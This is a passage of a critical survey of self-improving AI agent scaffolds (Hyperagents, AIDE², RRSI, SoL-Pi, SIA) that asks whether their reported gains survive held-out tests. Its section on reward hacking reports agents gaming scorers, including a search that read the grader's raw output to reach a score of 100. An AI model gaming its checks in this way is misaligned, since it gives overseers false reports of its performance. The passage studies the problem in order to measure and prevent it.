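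The first hyperagent is deliberately simple. Its task agent makes a single model call. Its meta agent has a command line and a file editor, and it receives the location of the code, the results of earlier versions and the number of iterations left. As before, an archive stores every version, and people set the rules for choosing parents and scoring agents.

Most of the experiments use tasks other than coding, which helps to separate an agent's skill at the task from its skill at modifying itself. Coding benchmarks mix the two, whereas an agent that learns to write better poetry, to use Zhang and colleagues' example, doesn't thereby learn to edit its own code. Zhang and colleagues trained hyperagents on two such tasks at once. One was to predict whether a machine learning conference had accepted a paper, and the other was to write a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged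 robot's behaviour during training. The agents practised on rewards for walking forward, and in the final test they had to write a reward that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible.

The table gives median test scores from five runs of 100 iterations.

| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with the first meta agent making every edit | 0.0 | 0.213 |
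| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by hand to these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |

Hyperagents did significantly better on both tasks than the version with a fixed meta agent, but not significantly better than the Darwin Gödel Machine once people had rewritten its instructions for the new tasks. The system seems to have found on its own roughly what an engineer would otherwise have had to supply. On Polyglot, hyperagents did about as well as the original Darwin Gödel Machine, and their score on the full benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%.

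### Measuring the ability to improve

A higher task score at the end of a run doesn't show which part of the hyperagent got better. Zhang and colleagues therefore defined a measure for the meta agent alone, "improvement@k" or imp@k. A meta agent M starts from a task agent A and produces up to k new task agents, while M itself stays the same. Let A* be the new agent with the best score on a validation set. Then

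imp@k = test score of A* − test score of A

The imp@k metric is nearly the same as I(m, a), the measure defined earlier for comparing meta agents. But imp@k limits only the number of attempts, so one meta agent may still use more computation per attempt than another.

Zhang and colleagues gave hyperagents from the paper review and robot reward runs a new task, grading solutions to math problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. They then mixed old and new parts to find out which mattered. Each row gives the median of five runs with k = 50, followed by the 95% confidence interval.

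| Meta agent | Task agent at the start | imp@50 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | Initial | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.130) |
| Initial | From the earlier runs | 0.100 (0.0 to 0.560) |
| From the earlier runs | Initial | 0.620 (0.550 to 0.660) |
| From the earlier runs | From the earlier runs | 0.630 (0.540 to 0.630) |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent. Something in the code it had acquired while working on other tasks made it far better at producing a maths grader. Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine showed no such benefit, with a median imp@50 of 0.0.

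The evolved meta agents had acquired tools for keeping track of their own work. One wrote a program that recorded every version's score and calculated whether recent versions were better than older ones. Another tool stored conclusions and plans. In one entry, the meta agent noted that version 55 was the most accurate at paper review but rejected too many papers, while version 64 was less accurate but better balanced, and it planned to combine their strengths. It later recorded that a correction had gone too far, because version 66 accepted 94% of the papers. Lee and colleagues' Meta-Harness improved a great deal when people gave its meta agent full records of past attempts, whereas Hyperagents developed a simpler form of record-keeping without being told to.

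### How much of the gain was a formatting repair?

The initial task agent scored 0.0 in maths grading because it returned its answers in the wrong format, and the scoring program counted all of them as wrong. The score is therefore not evidence that the model couldn't grade. The same thing happened in paper review, where Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that part of the early improvement came from learning the required format.

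The spread in results suggests that this problem had a large effect. With only five runs, the confidence interval of a median covers roughly the range from the worst run to the best. So when the initial meta agent started from an evolved task agent, it seems to have reached about 0.56 in one run and at most 0.10 in at least half of them. This pattern would arise if a run could gain most of the score as soon as it got past an obstacle such as the format. The evolved meta agents got past it in every run, and their worst run reached about 0.55.

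Diagnosing a format error from a list of zeros is a real but narrow improvement skill, which the initial meta agent mostly lacked. The evolved meta agent's advantage at improving an agent that already works would be smaller than the 0.63 gain suggests. In one relevant experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave an evolved meta agent a strong hand-made grader, ProofAutoGrader, as its starting task agent. After 200 iterations, during which the meta agent could also edit itself, the test score rose from 0.670 to 0.700, and accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 0.561 to 0.601. These gains are useful, but they are about a twentieth the size of the 0.63 gain.

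The format problem may also have affected the robot results. The system gave each new agent a short trial on both tasks, and if the agent failed either trial, the system did not evaluate it further on the other task. A fixed meta agent that never repaired the paper-review format would have received little feedback about its robot rewards. Some of the gap between 0.213 and 0.372 may come from this rule.

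### Does the advantage grow?

If improvements to the meta agent compound, an evolved hyperagent should pull further ahead of a new one as both continue to improve themselves. Zhang and colleagues ran both for 200 iterations on maths grading and let them edit every part of the program. The evolved hyperagents reached a median of 0.640 and the new ones 0.610, which is not a significant difference.

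The new hyperagents nearly caught up with the evolved ones, which had a head start. This is some evidence for self-improvement, since the initial meta agent had achieved almost nothing in 50 iterations when it could not change. The longer runs had four times as many iterations, however, so self-editing may not explain all of the gain. The comparison also shows no sign of acceleration. The evolved meta agents had already reached 0.630 after 50 iterations without editing themselves, and another set of runs, four times as long and with self-editing allowed, ended only 0.010 higher.

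Zhang and colleagues point out that gains get harder at higher scores. That may explain some of the slowdown, but there was still room to improve, since the run that started with ProofAutoGrader reached 0.700.

*Hyperagents* describes the meta-level gains as "compounding across runs", but a non-significant difference can't support that description. Elsewhere, Zhang and colleagues write more carefully that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". They note that the set of tasks, the base models, the scoring and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents all stayed fixed. The results do support the narrower claim that a system can improve its own improvement procedure and that the better procedure can work on a new kind of task.

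### AIDE² and its seven accepted changes

Weco AI announced AIDE² in July 2026 and published a full paper in September. All the paper's authors work at Weco, and the human-designed agent they use for comparison is the company's own product, so Weco has a commercial interest in the result.

Each inner agent in AIDE² receives a working program and tries to improve its score on some measure within a fixed dollar budget, rather than fixing bugs or answering questions. The tasks cover machine learning, heuristic algorithms and the design of scaffolds for other agents. An inner agent's grade therefore measures how well it improves software, a skill much closer to rewriting an agent than the skills measured by ordinary coding scores.

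Srikanth and colleagues report that in the main eight-day run, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, the system accepted seven, and the best agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which took two years of human work, scored 0.749. The final agent also matched or beat the production agent on four outside benchmarks, which covered algorithm contests, machine learning competitions, research code and weather forecasting. An earlier version, from step 47, beat the final one on two of the four.

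The rewrites deal with familiar engineering problems. The starting agent always worked on its best solution and put the full history of the run into every prompt. The final agent switches between five strategies, such as a cautious edit or an aggressive rewrite, and regularly tries a new direction from its best solution. It also replaces the full history with short summaries, which made typical prompts 7 to about 50 times shorter on the outside benchmarks. Shorter prompts cost less, so the same budget can pay for more attempts.

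Not every change was useful. One new rule was meant to keep the agent from choosing a solution that had scored well by luck, but in a replay of the outside tests it never changed the agent's choice. Another edit repaired a scoring script that abandoned all its test cases whenever one failed. The repair was legitimate, but it may have raised the grade without making the agent better at research. It cannot explain the gains on the outside benchmarks.

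Srikanth and colleagues present the seven accepted rewrites as a sustained trend. A simple calculation shows why the number alone is weak evidence that the rewrites built on each other. Suppose that the starting agent and all 99 rewrites had grades drawn independently from the same distribution. The second agent would beat the first with probability 1/2, the third would set a new record with probability 1/3, and so on. The expected number of new records is then

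1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

Two further runs accepted four and two rewrites, for an average of 4.3 across the three runs. The gains on outside benchmarks are real, but a search can also achieve real gains by making many independent attempts and keeping the best. In the first run, the system accepted rewrites at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, so improvements did not arrive faster as the run went on.

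### The improved agent as the improver

Weco's production agent proposed all 99 changes in the main run, so the search had a fixed meta agent and none of the improved agents did any rewriting. Srikanth and colleagues tested an improved agent as the improver only afterwards, in the ignition test.

Srikanth and colleagues started six new searches of 50 steps each from the agent from step 47. A copy of that agent proposed the rewrites in three of the searches, and the production agent proposed them in the other three. The searches ended with an average grade of 0.780 for the step-47 agent and 0.782 for the production agent. The step-47 agent reached its final level after roughly 20 steps, compared with roughly 40 for the production agent, but the researchers consider three runs on each side too few to establish a difference.

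The test also compares the agent from step 47 with the production agent rather than with the agent from step 0, so it doesn't establish whether AIDE² became better at improving agents. The production agent is probably much stronger than the starting agent. A tie with it would indicate considerable progress if the starting agent would have done badly as the improver, but no progress if the starting agent would have done just as well. Srikanth and colleagues report no run that would decide between these possibilities.

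A better improver may also have had little room to show its advantage. The main run, the three searches by the improved agent and the three by the production agent all ended near 0.78. If the frozen inner model can't score much higher on these tasks, the final grades would be similar whichever agent made the edits, and speed would be the better measure. The improved agent appears faster in the early figures.

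### Do better models write better updates?

*Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) independently varied the model that updates a scaffold and the model that uses it, with seven models in the first role and six in the second. If a much more capable model writes updates that are hardly better, a modest gain from a better scaffold is unlikely to improve the updates more.

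The updating model read records of past attempts and wrote advice for later ones. It could add or change written procedures, called skills, on SWE-bench Verified and on SkillsBench, which tests agents' use of them. On MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, it could also change prompts and memories. It could not change the tools or the program that ran the agent. Each task was scored before the updating model saw the results, so the agent never attempted a task using advice based on that same task.

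When gains were averaged over three task agents, the best and worst updating models differed by at most 3.1 percentage points on any benchmark. No model was consistently best. Qwen3-235B produced the largest gain on SWE-bench (8.2 points) but the smallest on MCP-Atlas (0.6). On SkillsBench, the small model Qwen3.5-9B produced the largest gain, 3.8 points, compared with 2.3 for Claude Opus 4.6. In one task, agents without a new skill kept missing a data-filtering step. Qwen3.5-9B and Opus each wrote a skill with essentially the same instructions, and either skill was enough for the agent to solve the task.

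Lin and colleagues conclude that the ability to write updates is "flat" across models. This conclusion depends partly on comparing gains in points rather than as ratios. The gains were small, so a difference of two or three points can mean that one model's updates helped more than twice as much as another's, as with Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-235B on SkillsBench. But the models' ranking changed from one benchmark to the next, which suggests that these differences do not reflect a stable skill.

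The finding seems to conflict with earlier experiments. GPT-4 could improve its own improver when GPT-3.5 could not, and Hao and colleagues got much better scaffolds from Claude Opus 4.5 than from GPT-5 mini. This may be because the models in those experiments had to write working code, while those in Lin and colleagues' study mostly wrote advice. A small model may be able to notice and describe a missing step, yet break a program when it tries to restructure it. The study therefore weakens the case for compounding more for systems that improve through notes and skills than for systems that rewrite code.

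Agents' gains from updates varied far more. The table shows each model's starting score as a task agent and its largest gain with any of three updating models.

| Task agent's model | SWE-bench Verified | Largest gain | SkillsBench | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% | 4.4 | 0.0% | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% | 19.3 | 4.7% | 1.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2% | 15.8 | 0.0% | 7.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% | 2.4 | 5.8% | 15.1 |
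| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 2.8 | 24.4% | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% | 2.6 | 25.6% | 5.8 |

Weak models often didn't open the advice, or opened it and didn't follow it. On SkillsBench, Qwen3-32B opened a skill in only 25% of its attempts and followed the instructions in only 14% of those. Opus opened one in 96% of its attempts and followed it in 76% of those. Qwen3-235B opened skills as often as Opus but followed them in only 35% of those attempts.

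Lin and colleagues suggest that strong models gained less for a different reason: they already solved most of the tasks they could. This fits the results on SWE-bench, but it fits less well on SkillsBench, where Opus failed about three-quarters of the tasks before any updates and still gained only 5.8 points. The pattern is discouraging for a system that improves itself, because the same quality of advice may help the agent less as it gets better. Its updates would then have to keep improving just to maintain the pace.

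### An optimiser with a memory

Hyperagents acquired a memory for their own improvement work, and it seems to have helped. Yusen Hu's Carnegie Mellon master's thesis, *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents* (2026), tested a similar idea under harder conditions, where an agent sees each task only once, as it might in ordinary use, and has to collect lessons that will help with later tasks.

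The thesis builds on ACE, a scaffold that writes such lessons into a growing playbook for the agent. In the standard version, the program that updates the playbook has no memory of its own work. Hu built two variants that gave it one, so that it could learn from earlier tasks how to write better updates. In one variant, the program also practised beforehand on tasks it could retry. On AppWorld, the set of simulated apps, neither variant reliably beat the version without this memory. With a smaller model, the memory led to a much longer playbook and worse results.

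AppWorld should have been a favourable test, because its tasks are related and reuse the same apps. But the result doesn't contradict *Hyperagents*, because a hyperagent can try many versions on the same tasks and discard the bad ones, including those with an unhelpful memory. Hu's optimiser had a human-designed memory and could not go back and test whether an update had helped.

On Toolathlon, a harder and more varied benchmark, even the ordinary playbook brought no consistent benefit. Hu examined 74 tasks and found problems with the benchmark in all of them. In 35, there was also good evidence that the agent had made a mistake. The other 39 failures each looked like a reason to change the agent, but contained no clear mistake for an optimiser to learn from. The share of faulty tasks in the whole benchmark is probably lower, because Hu chose tasks that agents often failed.

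## Do the gains hold on tasks the search never saw?

A benchmark can mislead a search even if every task is sound. A search that tries many agents and keeps the highest scorer will tend to pick one whose high score is partly luck. It may also keep changes that help only on those tasks. To find out whether a scaffold has really improved, researchers have to score it on tasks that weren't used to choose it.

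### How selection inflates the winner's score

Suppose a search produces 16 equally good agents. Each would solve half of all tasks in the long run, and the search tests each one on 50 tasks. The standard deviation of a score is then

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 7.1 percentage points

On average, the best of 16 such scores lies 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The winner therefore scores about 62.5%, and the search seems to have gained 12.5 points although nothing has improved. On new tasks, the winner's expected score is still 50%. The winning score would rise to nearly 68% with 100 agents, or fall to about 54% with 16 agents and 500 tasks.

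Real candidates do differ in ability, so part of a winner's lead is usually genuine. If true ability varies among candidates with standard deviation s, and test noise has standard deviation e, the genuine share of the winner's lead over the average candidate is about

s² / (s² + e²)

With noise of 7 points and true differences of 3 points, this comes to about 15%.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in small language models that rewrote their own instructions for classifying questions, sorting bank customers' queries and solving school mathematics problems. A loop kept a rewrite if it scored higher on a fixed set of selection items, and Hu and Tang then scored the final instructions on 600 other items. The loop's own score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256.

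The problem was worst when there was little left to improve. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites were better than the instructions they would replace. When a newer model started from instructions that already worked well, the reported gains from loops with 16 selection items were 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, but the real results were a loss of 2.2 points and no change.

Noise can also reduce the real gain by leading the search to build on the wrong candidates. On question classification, the larger selection set raised the smaller model's real gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points, although it made no clear difference in mathematics. Hu and Tang studied instructions, not agent code. Agents' results also vary from one attempt to the next, which would probably increase the inflation. The Darwin Gödel Machine gained less on the full Polyglot benchmark than on its search tasks, which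 is consistent with this inflation.

### Gains that stay on one benchmark

Some changes do help on the search tasks but fail elsewhere. New tasks from the same benchmark can reveal that a change fits only a few individual tasks, but detecting a change that fits the benchmark's format or scoring rules requires a different benchmark.

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran the first kind of test on Agentic Harness Engineering, whose reported gain on Terminal-Bench 2 was about seven points. They divided the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version, into 45 for the search, 10 for choosing the best scaffold and 34 for the final test. The average test score across three models was 63.2% both before and after the search. One model gained 1.2 points, one lost 1.4 and one stayed the same.

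A second experiment used the same tasks for search and scoring. Five independent attempts with the starting scaffold solved 82.0% of the tasks at least once, while five rounds of scaffold redesign, with one attempt per round, solved 79.0%. Where earlier work reported successes over many rounds of search, the gains may therefore have come mostly from the number of attempts. However, the search was short, and 34 test tasks are too few to rule out a gain of a few points.

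Redesign worked much better when it didn't need to transfer. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar visual games, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed scaffold and 77.5 when it could rewrite its memory, skills and tools while playing, with the same budget of 2,000 actions. But each redesign served a single game. An agent has to redesign its scaffold again for every new game, so the gains don't accumulate in the way the argument for acceleration requires.

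Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong (2026) argue in *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* that researchers typically report self-improving agents as successes on the one benchmark where they help. They compared several methods that improve an agent by rewriting the advice in its prompt, using the same model for every method on a given benchmark. Dynamic Cheatsheet, which updates its notes as it works, scored 70.7% on household tasks in a text-based world, compared with 64.6% for the plain agent. But on a simulated shopping site, it scored 0.14, compared with 0.43 for the plain agent.

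In their own method, the agent practises on one set of tasks and rewrites its advice, but a rewrite becomes the new best version only if it scores strictly higher on a second set. If no rewrite does, the method returns the plain agent, as it did on the shopping site, where every rewrite made the agent worse.

When Nguyen and colleagues removed the gate and chose versions by their practice scores, the winner solved 100% of the practice tasks but only 66.7% of the test tasks. The gated version solved 67.3% of the test tasks, so the gate made almost no difference to the final agent in this experiment. The plain agent solved 63.6%, so anyone who judged the ungated version by its practice score alone would have overestimated its gain about twelvefold. Passing the gate also doesn't guarantee improvement on tasks outside it. On two other benchmarks, the gated agent scored slightly below the plain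 one, within the range of chance.

### RRSI: restraining the search

Researchers at Google and three universities tried to make the search itself produce changes that transfer. Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, borrow the idea of regularisation from machine learning, where it means penalising complexity so that a model doesn't fit the accidents of its training data. Their system, Regularized Recursive Self-Improvement, may edit any part of a scaffold. Five rules restrict how it does so:

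1. **A limit on edits.** A candidate may combine three or four separate changes at the start of a run, but only one by the end. Large bundles have more ways to fit the search tasks by accident, and they make it hard to tell which change helped.
2. **A check for benchmark-specific content.** Before any scoring, a critic model reads the code changes. It rejects those that contain task names, answers or other logic specific to the benchmark.
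3. **A noise band.** The researchers first score the unchanged scaffold repeatedly to see how much its result varies. In coding, the band was 3 successes out of 178 attempts. A gain inside the band earns little or no credit, and a candidate that falls below the best score so far by more than the band is out.
4. **A price for extra computation.** In coding, a candidate may use 10% more tokens than the current scaffold, plus 25% for each additional success, provided that its gain exceeds the noise band. One candidate gained 3 successes but cost 26% more, so the system rejected it.
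5. **Pruning.** If changes to some type of component have brought no gain for four or five rounds, the system tells the meta agent to remove them.

The size of the edit limit in round t of T follows a cosine curve, rounded to a whole number:

b(t) = b_min + (b_max − b_min) · ½(1 + cos(πt/T))

The meta agent also receives a history of every change the system has tested. If progress stalls, it has to devote part of its effort to components it hasn't yet tried changing. The meta agent's own procedure never changes, so "recursive" here means only that each accepted scaffold is the starting point for the next round.

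Xia and colleagues searched on one benchmark in each of three fields and then ran the final scaffold on five out-of-distribution benchmarks with different kinds of tasks, tools or scoring.

| Searched benchmark and model | Gain there, in points | Gain on other benchmarks, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14.1 | SWE-bench Verified 2.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.0 | SWE-bench Verified 1.8 |
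| Harvey LAB (legal work), Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.1 | JobBench 4.7, APEX-Agents 3.7, GDPval 3.5 |
| EngDesign (engineering), Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.9 | Frontier-Eng 4.3 |

The scaffold improved scores on every benchmark, but the size of the search gain did not reliably predict the gains on other tasks. The largest search gain, 14.1 points, came with a gain of only 2.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, while the smallest, 1.1 points, came with gains of 3.5 to 4.7 points elsewhere.

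The legal experiment also included a search without the five rules. The last score in the table is the average of three benchmarks of office work: JobBench, GDPval and APEX-Agents.

| Scaffold | Search tasks | Other tasks from the same benchmark | Three other benchmarks | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 | 1.56 million |
| Search without the rules | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 | 3.80 million |
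| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 2.42 million |

The unrestricted search gained three times as much as RRSI on the search tasks, but only 0.6 points on the other benchmarks, where RRSI gained 3.9. Testing only on unseen tasks from the same benchmark would hardly have shown this difference, since the two scaffolds were 0.3 points apart there.

The contents of the scaffolds help to explain this. Meta-Harness, which also did well on the legal search tasks, added a mandatory 730-word work method that largely restated how the benchmark grades answers. The method didn't mention any specific task, so a simple check for leaked answers would have missed it. Meta-Harness gained 0.9 points on the other three benchmarks. RRSI accepted only four of 32 candidate changes. All four concern a last check before the agent finishes, such as whether a value in the source documents is missing from everything the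 agent has written, which is useful in most office work.

Another earlier system, HarnessX, had a reported average gain of 14.5%, but *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a blog survey of the field, points out that this gain was on the same tasks the system had optimised for. In Xia and colleagues' comparison, HarnessX gained 2.4 points on the search tasks and, on average, nothing on the three other benchmarks.

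RRSI's gains look fairly reliable. Xia and colleagues repeated every main search, and the average on the three office benchmarks was 43.7 the second time. Simulators grade the engineering designs, so those results don't depend on a judging model. But RRSI's legal scaffold uses 55% more tokens than the starting one, and they did not give the starting scaffold the same extra computation, so some of the improvement may come from doing more work on each task.

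### SoL-Pi: savings that transferred

Gains may transfer more easily when a search aims to lower costs rather than raise scores. In *SoL-Pi*, an NVIDIA-led project, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to make an existing scaffold, Pi, more economical. The agents started with 152 ideas and tested changes in 535 environments, most of them built from real software repairs. The researchers set the measures of success and the permitted loss of performance beforehand, and the agents could not change either. The search never used results from EdgeBench, the final benchmark.

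Four changes survived:

- The agent can edit a file and run a follow-up command in a single request.
- At the end of a step in its plan, it shortens the conversation so far if the expected savings exceed the cost.
- After two requests, a short excerpt replaces any large output, and the agent can retrieve the rest when needed.
- A cheaper model extracts the important lines from long logs, and a program checks that its quotations are exact.

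On 51 EdgeBench tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model used in the search, SoL-Pi processed 49.0% fewer tokens than Pi and cost 33.2% less. With Claude Opus 5, which the search had not used, the savings were 44.7% and 33.5%. Liu and colleagues describe performance as comparable, though SoL-Pi's average score was about 6% lower than Pi's with both models (roughly 42 against 45). On Terminal-Bench 4, SoL-Pi solved 15 of 63 tasks and Pi solved 18, so the saving per solved task was only 11.6%. Eleven of the 51 EdgeBench tasks had also helped decide whether to accept finished candidates, so that benchmark was not fully separate from the search.

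The project also reports a "Performance" version that scored higher than Pi with both models. Liu and colleagues tested each of the four changes separately on EdgeBench and reported the highest scorer for each model, which was a different change each time. The reported scores come from the same tasks used to pick the highest scorers, so this is a small example of the selection problem.

Some outside evidence supports the savings themselves. *HarnessMinusMinus* (2026) tested SoL-Pi on 32 scenarios from GAIA2, a benchmark for digital assistants. SoL-Pi used about 71% fewer tokens than Pi and succeeded in 33.3% of attempts, compared with 20.8% for Pi. Scaffolds can also differ far more in cost than in ability. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found similar success rates for several scaffolds, but with one model a solved task cost about three times as much under Claude Code as under OpenCode.

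SoL-Pi probably transferred well because its search covered many environments and because most long tasks involve the same kinds of waste, such as repeatedly sending a long log to the model. Liu and colleagues propose using the savings from a cheaper scaffold to run a larger search, which might find an even cheaper one, but they did not test this in their experiment. Even if it works, halving the cost of each trial doubles the number of trials only once, so the loop would need further savings of similar size to continue.

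### How common is reward hacking?

Reward hacking also produces gains that disappear outside the search. Unlike gains from luck, they don't average out over more tasks, because every task with the same loophole gives the same false reward.

An earlier study that *SpecBench* (2026) reprints measured the problem in agents that repeatedly optimised code. On KernelBench, where agents try to make programs for graphics chips run faster, 73.8% of the optimisations raised the agent's score but brought no gain under more realistic tests. On ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm problems, the figure was 46.8%. The share of such cases rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. A longer search gives an agent more chances to find a loophole, and once the easy improvements are gone, a loophole may be the quickest way to a higher score.

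These numbers include code that merely happens to suit an unrepresentative test, as well as deliberate cheating. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, warns against combining different kinds of reward hacking into one rate. It recommends that researchers report what the agent could see, how many runs they made, and whether the behaviour continued after they closed the loophole.

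The rate can fall as a scaffold improves. Srikanth and colleagues found that, on tasks outside the search, it fell from 55% for AIDE²'s starting agent to 32% for its final one. They could not tell which rewrites caused the drop.

Reward hacking is hard to prevent in advance. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using Google DeepMind's code-evolving system AlphaEvolve, reports that reward hacks remained common even though a critic model checked the experiments for known problems beforehand. In an extreme case from *Harmony Harness* (2026), a scaffold search that could read the grader's raw output reached a measured score of 100, but none of the security improvement carried over to other tasks.

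### What hidden tests can and cannot fix

Hiding the tests stops an agent from writing a solution that satisfies only the examples it can see, and running the scorer on a separate machine stops the agent from altering it. These measures address the most direct forms of reward hacking, but several problems remain.

First, the tests may be hidden from only one part of the system. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the model that proposed changes to the agent could see the tests, although the agent fixing a bug could not. Even if no component can see the tests, each decision to keep or reject a candidate gives the search some information about them. AIDE² selects agents using data they never see, but the best of 100 private scores is just as likely to be due to luck as the best of 100 public ones.

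A hidden test can also be wrong. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The tests for some problems required details that the task description never mentioned, such as a particular function name. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a later audit of SWE-bench Pro, also found tests so lenient that they accepted incomplete repairs, and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

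Finally, even when a task is withheld from the search, the base model's training data may have included it or similar tasks.

### The decline of SWE-bench Verified

This last problem was one reason OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. OpenAI says in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that progress on the benchmark no longer reflects meaningful progress in real software development. The benchmark's tasks come from public software projects, which many AI developers use as training data. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and for some tasks each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after its second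 audit.

The earlier SICA and Darwin Gödel Machine experiments compared scaffolds around the same frozen model, so the first and last versions had access to the same memorized material. Their gains are therefore more trustworthy than their absolute scores. Memorization could still distort the gains, because a scaffold that makes several attempts gives the model more chances to reproduce a known repair. This advantage would disappear on new software. Testing on other public projects of the same age doesn't solve the problem, because the model may have been trained on those as well.

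Flawed tests matter most for scores near the top of the scale. The audit implies that at least 82 of the 500 problems, or about 16%, have serious faults, so an agent that solved every problem except those would score about 84%. The Darwin Gödel Machine's 50% on its subset is well below that level, but RRSI's rise from 82.0% to 83.8% is close to it. That 1.8-point gain is therefore weak evidence of transfer in coding, and the office and engineering benchmarks are better evidence for RRSI.

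### What a convincing transfer test would include

Researchers would have to freeze the scaffold before they looked at the test results, and a poor result could not go back into the search. The rest of the test would need:

- **Unfamiliar tasks.** They should come from several benchmarks whose format and scoring differ from those of the search. At least some should be private tasks that people wrote after the model's training.
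- **Enough data.** Hu and Tang found that 64 unused items remove the average bias from a reported gain, but a single estimate is still off by about 6 points. Measuring a gain of a few points takes several hundred items. Repeating the whole search would show how much depends on one lucky run.
- **A fair opponent.** The new scaffold should compete with a good human-made scaffold on the same model. If it costs as much to run as the starting scaffold or more, *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) also calls for a comparison with repeated attempts by the starting scaffold, using the same total computation.
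- **An inspection of the successes.** People should examine a sample of the solutions, since a score alone can't distinguish a real repair from a loophole.

RRSI meets more of these conditions than most earlier work, but it lacks the comparison at equal computation. The conditions all concern an agent's skill at its tasks. To test whether skill at making improvements transfers, researchers would have to compare the evolved agent with the original as meta agents in a new field, as *Hyperagents* did with its mathematics graders, but with a starting agent that already works.

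## What limits the gains when the underlying model and the test stay fixed?

Searches for better scaffolds tend to level off, as the AIDE² searches did near a grade of 0.78. One possible reason is that the frozen base model cannot do much better with any scaffold. Another is that the test can no longer distinguish good agents from better ones. Both produce a similar plateau in scores, but a stronger model would help with the first problem and a harder test with the second.

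### Does a scaffold add anything the model lacks?

In *SIA*, Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues (2026) describe a system that rewrites an agent's scaffold and also trains its model. They justify the training by claiming that in earlier systems, which left the model frozen, scaffold edits mostly improved parsing, retries and tool-call handling, and rarely produced specialist reasoning that the base model could not have produced with some prompt.

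Most published edits fit this description. The Darwin Gödel Machine gave itself a finer editing tool and extra attempts, and the edits kept in the Self-Harness experiments by Zhang and colleagues were also practical repairs. In *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a much stronger designer, GPT-5.6 Sol, made similar changes. It wrote tools for searching the web and reading pages, made the agent record which file, page and cell its evidence came from, and stopped it from sending emails that the user wanted only as drafts.

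Such edits can still take an agent beyond what its base model does alone. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) shows that a model may be able to carry out every step of a scaffold but unable to represent the whole computation. For example, if a model can reliably delete one matching pair of brackets, a program that calls it repeatedly can check a deeply nested expression, even if the model fails to judge the whole expression at once.

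A scaffold can also supply knowledge, as one of SIA's experiments shows. The agent had to match Chinese criminal cases to 191 possible charges. The scaffold search built a conventional text classifier that learned from short sequences of characters in labelled cases. Accuracy rose from 13.5% to 50.0% with no change to the language model. This gain involved more than better parsing, because the classifier stored what it had learned about the charges outside the model.

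A scaffold cannot easily supply good judgement within a single step, which may be why the Self-Taught Optimizer's loop failed with weaker models.

### Training the model as well

SIA's task agent runs on the open model GPT-OSS-120B, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrites the agent's scaffold. When the score stops rising, SIA switches to reinforcement learning, which adjusts a small set of added weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

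| Task | First scaffold | Best scaffold, frozen model | Scaffold and training | Earlier best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal charges, accuracy | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% | 45.0% |
| Program for a graphics chip, speed score | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 | 1.292 |
| Removing noise from gene-activity data, quality score | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 | 0.240 |

The chip program is the clearest sign that the frozen model limits the gains. Scaffold changes made the program 14% faster, and training the model then made it about twelve times faster again.

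The other two results are harder to interpret. In the gene task, the further gain came from two lines of code that removed negative values and rounded the rest to whole numbers, since the data are counts. Hebbar and colleagues present this as knowledge that no scaffold edit can supply, but any meta agent could have written those two lines into a scaffold, even though the scaffold search missed them. In the legal task, training rewarded the model for writing better classification programs, and the researchers report that those programs ran on the test cases. The 70.1% may therefore partly reflect selection on the test.

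SIA also has no run that gives the frozen model as many further attempts as the training used. Reinforcement learning generates and scores many programs, so some of the gain could come from the extra attempts, even on the chip task. SIA doesn't test training without scaffold changes either.

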